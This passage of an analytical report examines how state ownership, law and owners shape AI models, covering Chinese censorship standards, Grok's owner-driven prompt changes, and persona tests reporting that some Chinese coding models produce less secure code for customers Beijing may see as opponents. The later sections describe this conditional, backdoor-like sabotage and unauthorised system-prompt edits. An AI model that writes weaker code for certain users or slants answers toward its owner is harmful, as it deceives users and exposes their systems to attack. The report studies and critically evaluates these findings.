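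Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the two Republican committee chairmen who wrote the report, want tighter federal restrictions on Chinese models. In the headline of their announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they say China is trying to get American companies "addicted". Their evidence includes classified briefings, as Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and the report has a classified annex. They may therefore know more than they have published, but outsiders can't check the classified material.

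If the account of the visits is right, the size of the state's shareholding doesn't predict how close a company is to the military. Government bodies own more than twice as large a share of Moonshot as they and Tsinghua together own of Zhipu. But this compares only two companies, and American investigators may have looked harder at Zhipu because it was already on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

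The chairmen also say that leading Chinese developers keep their prices low, despite heavy losses, with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A company that relies on such help has a reason to please officials even if the state has no votes in it. DeepSeek's second funding round suggests that it relies less on the state. Investors that weren't state-owned supplied almost three-quarters of the money, and DeepSeek had more offers than it wanted.

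### Washington buys into Intel

The US government became Intel's largest shareholder in August 2025, with a 9.9% stake. It paid mostly with money that Congress had set aside as grants for American chip factories. Two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The chief executive kept his job, and Trump praised him once the deal was done.

The government got very little formal control over Intel. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. But according to Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by the summer of 2026, though other chip companies' shares had also done well.

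Patterson and Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a count of 30 announced federal stakes in companies, worth $26.7 billion. They struggle to find a common strategy behind the deals, which several departments made.

### The proposals for OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested a government stake to the administration in 2025, according to Quartz. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was offering 5% and wanted other AI developers to give up similar stakes. Altman presents this as a way for the public to share in the profits from AI, but Mallaby suspects that OpenAI, which loses money, wants to show investors that the government will help it win business.

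The offer came while the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* points out that a government with a stake would have a financial interest in such decisions.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, wants to go much further. His bill, announced on 2 June, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The shares would go to a public fund, which would have votes and board seats and would pay dividends to Americans. Three days later Trump said of government stakes, "It would be a beautiful thing", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

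David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave the United States with a Chinese-style social credit system. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, is more worried about how the companies would benefit. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a strong reason to rescue it from bankruptcy and to go easy on it over safety. So far, the Intel stake fits Warren's concern better, since the government has used its influence mainly to help the company.

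None of these proposals has produced a stake in a leading AI developer. The latest public accounts of OpenAI's offer, from the summer, describe the talks as very preliminary, and Congress hasn't passed Sanders's bill. Axios reports that a deal with the AI companies would probably need an act of Congress, because no existing programme provides for it as the CHIPS Act did for Intel. A lawsuit challenges even the Intel stake, on the grounds that Congress must authorise the government to own part of a listed company. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would give such stakes a clearer legal basis.

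### How much control comes with the shares

| Company | Government's financial interest | Votes and other rights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Nearly 5% | Votes on about 0.4% |
| Moonshot's Chinese company | 18.1% | No direct shareholding; funds and partnerships hold the shares |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus Tsinghua's 3.5% | Outweighed by a group with 30.2% |
| ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary | 1% | A director with a say over strategy and top executives |
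| Intel | 9.9% | Votes mostly follow the board |
| OpenAI, as offered | 5% | Not settled |
| Largest US AI companies, under Sanders's bill | 50% | Votes and board seats |

The government's financial interest in ByteDance is the smallest in this table, but it comes with some of the clearest powers. A government's control depends on whether its stake brings the right to appoint people or block decisions. The CIA and the BND were able to have Crypto AG's machines rigged for decades because they owned the whole company and chose its managers. None of the government stakes in the Chinese AI start-ups comes close to giving that much control. Sanders's bill might, since a government with half the votes could block any shareholder decision.

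Ownership adds little if a government only wants something the law already entitles it to, such as DeepSeek's logs. It could matter more if the government wants a backdoor, which Chinese law doesn't clearly let state agencies demand. A shareholder that helps choose the executives could pick people who would agree to one.

The CAC's behaviour also suggests that shares give a government something its legal powers don't. The CAC could already regulate ByteDance's apps, order the company to remove posts and punish it for what it had published, yet it still arranged to put a director on the subsidiary's board. A director hears about plans before the company carries them out.

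The same stake might therefore make more difference in the United States than in China, because American companies can fight government orders in court. If the government had seats on OpenAI's board, its directors could propose at a meeting that the company alter a model, with no judge involved. They would still have to persuade the other directors, who have legal duties to the company and its shareholders, and engineers could still refuse to do the work. With a 5% stake and no board seat, the government would have little more formal power over OpenAI than it has now.

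### Whether a shareholder has reason to hold back

A government that owns shares in a developer loses money if customers stop trusting the developer's models. It therefore has more to lose if a hidden backdoor is exposed, but for DeepSeek the extra loss would be small. The company is worth about $92 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), so the state's stake of nearly 5% is worth about $4.5 billion. If a scandal halved DeepSeek's value, state-owned investors would lose about $2.2 billion, which is less than 1% of China's official annual defence budget. The loss would fall mostly on phone companies and financial firms, not on the intelligence agencies.

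The US government would have more at risk in OpenAI. The Decoder puts OpenAI's value at close to a trillion dollars, so a 5% stake would be worth nearly $50 billion, and a scandal that halved the company's value would cost the government nearly $25 billion. The risk of such a loss might deter routine spying, but probably not sabotage in a war.

How much a shareholder loses by tampering with a product also depends on whether the public finds out. An owner can protect the product's reputation by leaving it alone or by hiding the tampering. The CIA and the BND tampered with Crypto AG's products and hid it, even though exposure could have ruined a profitable business. Warren's objection leads to a similar concern about OpenAI, because a government that profits from a developer has less reason to investigate it or publish what it finds.

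If Washington buys a large stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, its allies may start to ask whether American AI companies are independent of their government, which Quartz calls "the Huawei problem in reverse." The United States would then lose trust among some foreign customers as soon as it bought the shares, even if it never misused a model.

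## What models may say: DeepSeek, GigaChat and Grok

DeepSeek's models avoided questions about Tiananmen Square long before a state fund bought shares in the company in June 2026, so a government evidently doesn't need to own a developer to influence what its models say. But Chinese law applies to every developer in the country, so DeepSeek alone can't show how much ownership matters. Russia offers a closer comparison, because the state holds just over half the shares in Sber, the bank that owns GigaChat, while private investors own GigaChat's main competitor, YandexGPT. In the United States, Grok comes from xAI, which Elon Musk founded and controlled throughout the incidents of 2025.

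### China's rules for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC, the internet regulator. Companies had done so for 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

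A testing standard from February 2024 is much more specific. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, explain that a national committee published it after drafting it with universities, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies. Developers must reject a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, and they may not use material that China blocks, such as Wikipedia. The finished model then has to pass three tests:

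- At least 90% of its answers to a sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable.
- It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions that it shouldn't answer.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 questions that it should answer.

The last test prevents a developer from passing by refusing everything political. Its subjects include China's political system and history, so the developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers as well as to refuse. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

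In August 2024 a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University released 2,100 practice questions. One is about how to criticise the system without directly disparaging Party leaders. None names Xi Jinping or the Tiananmen massacre, so developers must work out for themselves how to handle some of the most sensitive subjects. Mistakes can be expensive. Ito and Takaguchi recall that shares in the developer iFlytek fell by nearly 10% in October 2023 after its AI described Mao Zedong as "narrow-minded".

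The CAC also checks on companies after launch. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes its account of a campaign between April and July 2025, in which the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive content. The CAC didn't need a stake in either company to get these changes.

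The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in China, so they don't require DeepSeek to censor its answers to someone in Brazil. But any controls that the company trains into its published weights also affect the answers that person gets.

### How the controls enter a model

Some of the government's influence comes through the training text. Censors have spent decades removing accounts of protests from the Chinese internet, and state media articles are common in what remains. A model that learns from this text will tend to repeat the government's view even if its developer does not try to comply with the Measures.

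Developers add further controls in post-training. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that models from different developers all detected the same sensitive content but responded to it very differently. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused those about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Its English answers show that it had the facts, so missing training data can't explain the refusals.

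Filters on a hosted service may return an error, replace an answer with a stock message or end the conversation. Pan and Xu saw whole conversations disappear in their manual tests. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) treat errors and repeated stock messages as signs of a filter, and differently worded refusals as signs of post-training. This helps in guessing where a control comes from, but a model can also learn to repeat a stock message.

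### Comparing Chinese and American models

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had suppressed. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, Baichuan 60% and OpenAI's GPT-4o never. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

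Pan and Xu also tested other explanations for the gap. If training text alone caused it, the Chinese models should have been far more open in English. They were somewhat more open, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign developers. If Chinese models were simply more cautious or less capable, they should also have done badly on 30 less sensitive topics, but the gap there was much smaller. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the Measures took effect, refused just 10% of the time, though it came from a university, which may also have made it more open. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

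Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, kept each request the same and changed only where it was set. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in China, in the United States or in invented towns. Four leading Chinese models and four American ones refused the following shares of the English versions:

| Where the request was set | Chinese models | American models |
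|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| United States | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented towns | 28.5% | 0.3% |

In one example, Moonshot's Kimi explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request used Chinese city names, it refused and recommended official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was identical. The American models were also more reluctant to help with politics in China, but the difference was much smaller.

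Research on Chinese social media has found that censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could help people to organise. The Chinese models partly followed this pattern. They refused 54% of requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government, but they also refused 42% of requests that merely criticised it. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such criticism instead of helping to write it, three of the four correctly classified 95% of it as not organising anyone. The models may refuse criticism because private developers censor more than the state's own censors would, since the regulator punishes them for allowing too much. Ordinary safety training could also have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looked political.

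The American government has run its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models did. The rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. NIST isn't a neutral judge, and its announcement quotes the commerce secretary boasting that "American AI dominates". But its results are consistent with those of the academic studies.

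A second evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, found that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. But NewsGuard, which tracks false claims in the news, tested five Chinese models on ten pro-Beijing falsehoods and found that they behaved almost identically in English and Mandarin. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes similar results from more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, including prompts in French and Japanese. These tests used different models and questions, and some may also have measured the filters on a hosted service, whereas CAISI tested DeepSeek's models on its own machines.

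It is also unclear whether Chinese controls are getting stricter. China Media Project (2025) cited data showing that R1-0528, released in May 2025, was the most tightly controlled DeepSeek model at that point, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that Chinese models' alignment with the Party is deepening. But in December 2025 CAISI still ranked R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, even after testing the newer DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Censorship therefore seems to vary between releases rather than rise steadily.

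### What survives downloading and retraining

Because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have affected the answers. Some controls are therefore in the weights themselves.

Retraining removes many of the refusals. Ito and Takaguchi put 300 of the Chinese practice questions to 17 Chinese models, four models that Japanese companies had built on Alibaba's Qwen, and four of Meta's Llama models. They counted answers that refused or contained a stock disclaimer:

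- The Chinese models did so 40.7% of the time.
- The Japanese adaptations did so 11.7% of the time.
- The Llama models did so 5.8% of the time.

The Japanese models had thus lost about five-sixths of the difference between the Chinese models and Llama, although developers were mainly trying to improve the models' Japanese. The comparison is rough, since many of the 17 Chinese models weren't the basis for any of the Japanese ones. The researchers also searched for set phrases and cut each answer off after 100 tokens, so they could have missed fluent but one-sided answers.

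Some developers have tried to remove the controls. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained with about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics. Perplexity reported that the model answered freely and reasoned as well as before. Researchers at Northeastern University later found that refusals in line with the Party's views returned in a compressed version of a smaller R1 1776 model. The retraining had apparently suppressed the behaviour without fully erasing it.

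Refusals are also the easiest controls to find. Someone retraining a model can collect the questions it refuses and teach it to answer them. But developers struggled to remove the guided answers that Colville and colleagues found. They have to notice that an answer omits something before they can correct it.

### State media in American models

The Chinese government also influences models that American companies build. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. These models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, according to Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic don't answer to the CAC, but they train their models on internet text that includes articles by Chinese state media.

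Earlier research that Noels and colleagues cite found that Western models avoided subjects banned in China when researchers wrote to them in simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses, but not in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The effect seems to come from text written under censorship rather than from the Chinese language itself.

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) compared DeepSeek R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. The answers differed by model as well as by language, so training text explains only part of the gap between Chinese and American models.

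### GigaChat and YandexGPT

Comparing GigaChat with YandexGPT comes closest to isolating the effect of state ownership. Both developers are Russian, serve mainly Russian speakers, and must obey the same laws, including the ban on "false information" about the armed forces.

Noels and colleagues studied answers collected in late 2024, when researchers asked 14 models and model settings to describe 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and soldiers in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals, but GigaChat and YandexGPT both had very high refusal rates in Russian. Both refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and both sometimes replied with stock messages. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the American president at the time, YandexGPT returned only a message that many websites had information on the topic, with a link to Yandex's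 search engine.

YandexGPT was stricter than GigaChat on some measures, the opposite of what we would expect if state ownership made a model more restrictive. YandexGPT was among the models that most often refused in their own words and were most likely to leave out facts that nearly every other model mentioned. But the comparison was between a "Lite" version of YandexGPT and the largest GigaChat model, and a smaller model may refuse more because it knows less. YandexGPT also gave shorter answers, which have less room for facts.

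Yandex is not entirely free of the state either. Sber (then called Sberbank) held a golden share in Yandex from 2009 to 2019, then passed it to a foundation that could block the sale of large stakes. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent needed the Russian government's approval to sell the business to its present owners. Even a perfect test of these two models would therefore compare one from a state-owned company with one from a company the state can pressure.

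An earlier study, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), includes the same answers but groups Russian models together instead of comparing GigaChat with YandexGPT. So the evidence on this pair is thin. It comes from two models that are now two years old and from questions about individual people, rather than about the war in Ukraine or protests in Moscow. It shows that a private Russian developer can be as restrictive as a state-owned one, but is too limited to measure how much difference ownership makes.

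### Other models with government backing

There is even less evidence from the Gulf. Buyl and colleagues measured how favourably each of 19 models described 3,991 public figures. One of the models was Jais, from the Abu Dhabi company G42, whose chairman is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. Jais came out at the conservative and nationalist end of the range, next to Silma, a much smaller model from a Saudi start-up. Silma's developers built it on Google's Gemma, while Google's own Gemini was near the opposite end. Retraining for Arabic-speaking users could have moved Silma that far, and may explain Jais's position just as well as G42's ties to the state would. Colville and colleagues also mention the UAE among countries where developers have adapted Chinese models in ways that censor or narrow discussion of human rights.

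Teuken, a German model partly funded by the federal government, was at the progressive end. Its developers wanted it to reflect European values better than models trained mostly on English. Nobody has suggested that a German minister dictated its answers. Teuken shows that public funding can support very different political outlooks, and that a developer's stated aims can show up in a model's answers without any censorship law.

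### Grok and its owner

Musk has often complained that other chatbots are too left-wing and has promised that Grok would seek the truth. In 2025 xAI repeatedly had to explain why Grok's answers seemed to follow his views or protect his reputation.

In February, users found that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI had made the change without asking. The company removed the instruction.

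In May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Musk, who grew up there, had made similar claims. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3.15 in the morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It began publishing the instructions and promised to stop employees changing them without review.

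In July, after Musk announced that Grok had improved, its published instructions told it "not to shy away" from politically incorrect claims that it could support with evidence. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please". xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the model. For 16 hours, it said, the change had brought back old instructions and made Grok echo extremist posts by users.

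That month xAI also released Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on topics such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for the company's or Musk's. The company then instructed the model to reach its own conclusions.

In November, Grok claimed that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and would be better than Jesus at rising from the dead, according to Uren's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025). Musk said that users had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts.

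These explanations may all be true. Praise for Hitler embarrassed the company, and nobody would deliberately design a model to bring up South Africa in a conversation about baseball. But Musk also changed Grok openly. On 10 July a user asked it for the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called this "idiotic" and promised to fix it. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of his favourite subjects. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by 11 July, updates had moved its answers to more than half of them to the right.

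Grok hasn't leaned the same way in every test. In late 2024 Buyl and colleagues found that it favoured people associated with national sovereignty more than Google's model did, but was similar to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In November 2025 Anthropic's test of political even-handedness scored Grok 4 about as highly as Claude. Such tests usually measure whether a model treats both parties' arguments alike, so they could miss a bias towards one person.

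If xAI's account of the May incident is right, one employee changed what Grok told millions of people about a political subject, overnight and without approval. A government could do the same at a company with such weak controls without owning shares in it, if someone with the right access cooperated.

### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after the Hitler posts, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The models must be "truth-seeking", which means they answer accurately and admit uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's main example is a Google image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's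 founders.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance requiring agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies should ask vendors for documents describing the model and its acceptable uses, and for a way to report biased answers. The order requires contracts to make a vendor pay for removing its model if the agency cancels because the vendor failed to fix a breach. But it lets vendors comply by disclosing a model's instructions or evaluations, and tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive details such as weights.

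Supporters see this as an ordinary condition of purchase. A tax office has good reason not to want a chatbot that lectures people or changes historical facts, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to other customers. The order acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

Critics object that President Trump's 2025 executive order on "woke AI" isn't neutral about which ideology it condemns. It names DEI, under which it lists systemic racism and unconscious bias, but gives no conservative example. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged the companies to resist it. A developer that trains one main model for all its customers might also change that model for everyone to protect its federal sales. If an agency tried to control what the model told other customers, the developer could cite a 2013 Supreme Court ruling that the government couldn't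 use grants to make American charities adopt its views as their own.

Buyl and colleagues found no neutral position from which to measure bias, and they warn that rules requiring neutrality are open to political abuse. An official who wants to punish a company can always find some of its model's answers that look partisan.

Grok was an early test of whether the government would apply the principles evenly. In August 2025 Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the budget office to bar Grok from federal use, partly because of its record on neutrality. In September the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer it across the federal government for 42 cents per agency. This supports the critics' view, although the guidance didn't exist yet and xAI had already changed the instructions it blamed for the worst posts.

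The order gives Washington leverage over developers, but much less than the CAC has. A Chinese company that fails the assessment can't launch its chatbot to the public in China, while an American company that ignores the order loses some government contracts but can keep selling the same model to everyone else.

### What ownership explains

The best comparisons hold some of the possible causes steady while another changes:

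| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat and YandexGPT | Law and main language | State or private ownership | Both refuse most in Russian and about people born in Russia |
| Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan | Law and language; neither is state-owned | Company and target market | Qwen describes figures who favour the US and Europe more warmly |
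| Google's Gemini and Grok | Law and language; both are private | Owner | Gemini is more progressive, Grok more nationalist |
| GPT-4o in English and Chinese | Owner and law | Language | It is more positive about Beijing in Chinese |

In China and Russia, state ownership adds little to what law and language already explain about what models say. DeepSeek had no state shareholder when CAISI tested it, and YandexGPT was about as guarded as GigaChat. Private owners in these countries still have some choice. Buyl and colleagues think that Alibaba wants Qwen to do well abroad, while Baidu builds mainly for Chinese users. Companies can also apply the same rules in different ways. Noels and colleagues found that Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese political figures but often left out information.

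Ownership matters more in the United States, where no law dictates what a private chatbot says about politics. Musk could get Grok's answers changed within a day because he disliked one of them. A government that controlled an American developer could do the same without needing a purchasing rule to persuade the company.

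## Tests of whether Chinese models write weaker code for some users

A model that won't discuss Tibet might also write worse code for a Tibetan bank. Since 2025, three companies have checked for this with persona tests, which give a model the same task for different customers. All three reported that some Chinese models wrote less secure code for people or organisations that Beijing might see as opponents, but none showed that the Chinese government wanted this.

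### DeepSeek-R1 and a control system in Tibet

The American security company CrowdStrike published the first of these tests in November 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers ran themselves using the published weights.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography, and paired each with 121 descriptions of the customer. One description was "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Others mentioned Uyghurs, Islamic State, named American companies or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. The model answered each combination five times, giving 30,250 answers.

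Another language model then graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). When the prompt named no customer, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, the share was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or 8 percentage points. R1 gave 250 answers for each customer description, so about 68 of the Tibet answers were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the 19% rate.

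R1 wrote a payment page for a financial institution in Tibet with secret values typed directly into the code. The code also wasn't valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use, yet R1's response described it as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for Uyghurs that never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and always found severe flaws. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

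R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes its reasoning included a note that the group was sensitive and a detailed plan for the program, but R1 still declined to write the code.

### Five models and a US federal agency

In May 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, tested four Chinese models and one American one. Booz Allen Hamilton's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) reports more than 2,800 trials, in which the models wrote, checked or modified software. For its main result, the company added up the flaws in each model's code and compared the score for an unnamed user with the score for a US government agency:

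- Qwen3-Coder's score rose by 130%, meaning that its code became much less secure.
- MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also got worse, one by 20% and the other by 5%.
- Kimi K2.5's score didn't change.
- Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 18%.

Kimi also had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, below Claude's, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out. This fits poorly with Booz Allen's summary, which describes the Chinese models' code as less secure in general. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, soon dropped the exception, listing Kimi among the models that wrote more vulnerable code for US government users.

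The company also asked the models to write software for US agencies working on subjects sensitive in China, such as an FBI app for Chinese whistleblowers. According to Help Net Security, MiniMax refused 80% of these requests, Qwen3-Coder 54%, Kimi 32%, DeepSeek 8% and Claude 2%. Many of the tasks had a Russian counterpart. For example, one task was to write a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and its counterpart was to write one to detect the Russian group Cozy Bear.

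This is a good design because a model that generally refuses military or police work should refuse both versions. But Booz Allen Hamilton's technical appendix claims that every Chinese developer's model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". That can't be right if DeepSeek refused only 8% of the sensitive tasks.

### Apps for American and Chinese contractors

The third study came out on 21 October 2026. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, describes how the company Hirundo repeatedly asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web app, changing only the customer. Users of the app would sign up, log in and store a secret. The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral customers.

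Hirundo then attacked the finished apps with BaxBench, a set of ready-made exploits from the Swiss university ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. Hirundo counted an app as hackable if at least one attack worked. This is a better measure than another model's opinion of the code because it shows that an attacker could get in.

The apps Qwen3-Coder built for the American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those it built for the Chinese one, according to the summary of Arghire's (2026) news story, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*. *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026) gives the absolute rates as 70% and 59%, so attackers could break into most of the apps built for either contractor.

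Luria reports two more gaps. Apps for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. When the prompt asked for secure code, the American contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's. Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and found none of the three gaps afterward.

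CrowdStrike had already run R1's weights itself, so its result couldn't have come from DeepSeek's servers either. Luria claims the first proof that the weakness is in the weights, but only the attempt to remove the gaps is new.

### How much of this could be chance

Researchers often call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. This threshold works for a single comparison, but CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions. If none of them had any real effect on the code, about six (121 × 0.05) would still look significant. About three would suggest worse code and three better code.

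Taken alone, the result for the Tibetan control system is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 250 answers in each group, chance would produce a gap this big about 3% of the time, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. A common but strict correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.04%. The 3% figure for the Tibetan result is far above that.

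It also seems to be the largest increase that CrowdStrike found, because the company's summary speaks of increases of "up to 50%". The largest of many noisy results is usually an overestimate. If every description had a true rate of 19%, the worst of them would still come out at about 25% through bad luck, not far below 27.2%. (These sums treat all the answers as independent, although five answers to the same task will often share a flaw.)

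The effect may still be real. If the differences were false alarms, we should expect as many for descriptions of American retailers as for Tibetan banks. CrowdStrike reports that code was significantly less secure when descriptions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a pattern that chance would rarely produce.

The full results could probably settle this. CrowdStrike lists 13 named organisations, 12 general settings and nine places or groups, counting "none" as an option in the last two lists. If each named organisation appeared once and every setting appeared with every place or group, there would be exactly 121 descriptions (13 + 12 × 9). Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong would then each appear in 12 descriptions and account for 3,000 answers. A rise of 8 points across 3,000 answers would be very hard to explain by chance. But CrowdStrike's write-up doesn't give the rate for each description,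 or mention any correction for testing so many.

Booz Allen's numbers are harder to judge. According to the appendix, only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs received a vulnerability score. An even spread over five models and 27 customer descriptions would give fewer than eight scored programs per combination. Qwen3-Coder's 130% could therefore depend on a handful of programs, and the main report gives no margin of error. Booz Allen attributes the missing scores to refusals, but there were probably other reasons too, because 70% of runs went unscored, twice the models' average refusal rate on the politically sensitive tasks.

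Hirundo's main gap is about as uncertain as CrowdStrike's. With 190 apps in each group, a gap of at least 11 points would appear by chance 2% to 3% of the time if there were no real difference, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 points. Hirundo made far fewer comparisons than CrowdStrike, but it still had some choice about which to emphasise. One of its headline gaps compares the American contractor with the Chinese one, while another compares the American contractor with a neutral customer and adds a security instruction. The gap for the Hong Kong group uses a different measure, leaked secrets. Four kinds of customer make six pairs, so the two measures allow twelve comparisons even without the security instruction.

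The evidence for Hirundo's fix is weaker than the evidence for the gap. If the 11-point gap between the two contractors fell to zero in the altered model, the margin of error on that change would be about 14 points either way, given 190 apps per group in both models. This comparison alone therefore can't rule out that the alteration did nothing. The disappearance of all three gaps is somewhat more convincing.

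### Code can change with a single character

A difference that isn't due to chance may still have nothing to do with politics. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made tiny random changes to coding requests and tested whether the resulting programs were still secure. When they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in one request, an older DeepSeek model left out a check that stops a malicious archive from writing files outside its own folder. *The Language of Security* (2026) also reports that removing one phrase from a request can change how secure the code is.

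This matters most for Hirundo's study, which used a single task. Building the same app 190 times can reliably show that two prompts lead to different code, but not why. Replacing "Chinese" with "US" changes both the customer's nationality and the wording, and Sternfeld and colleagues found that meaningless wording changes can have similar effects. To separate the effect of nationality from that of wording, Hirundo would need to request many different apps and phrase each request in several ways. CrowdStrike's study is less vulnerable to this problem because it used 50 tasks, and the random effects of one phrase on different tasks should partly cancel out.

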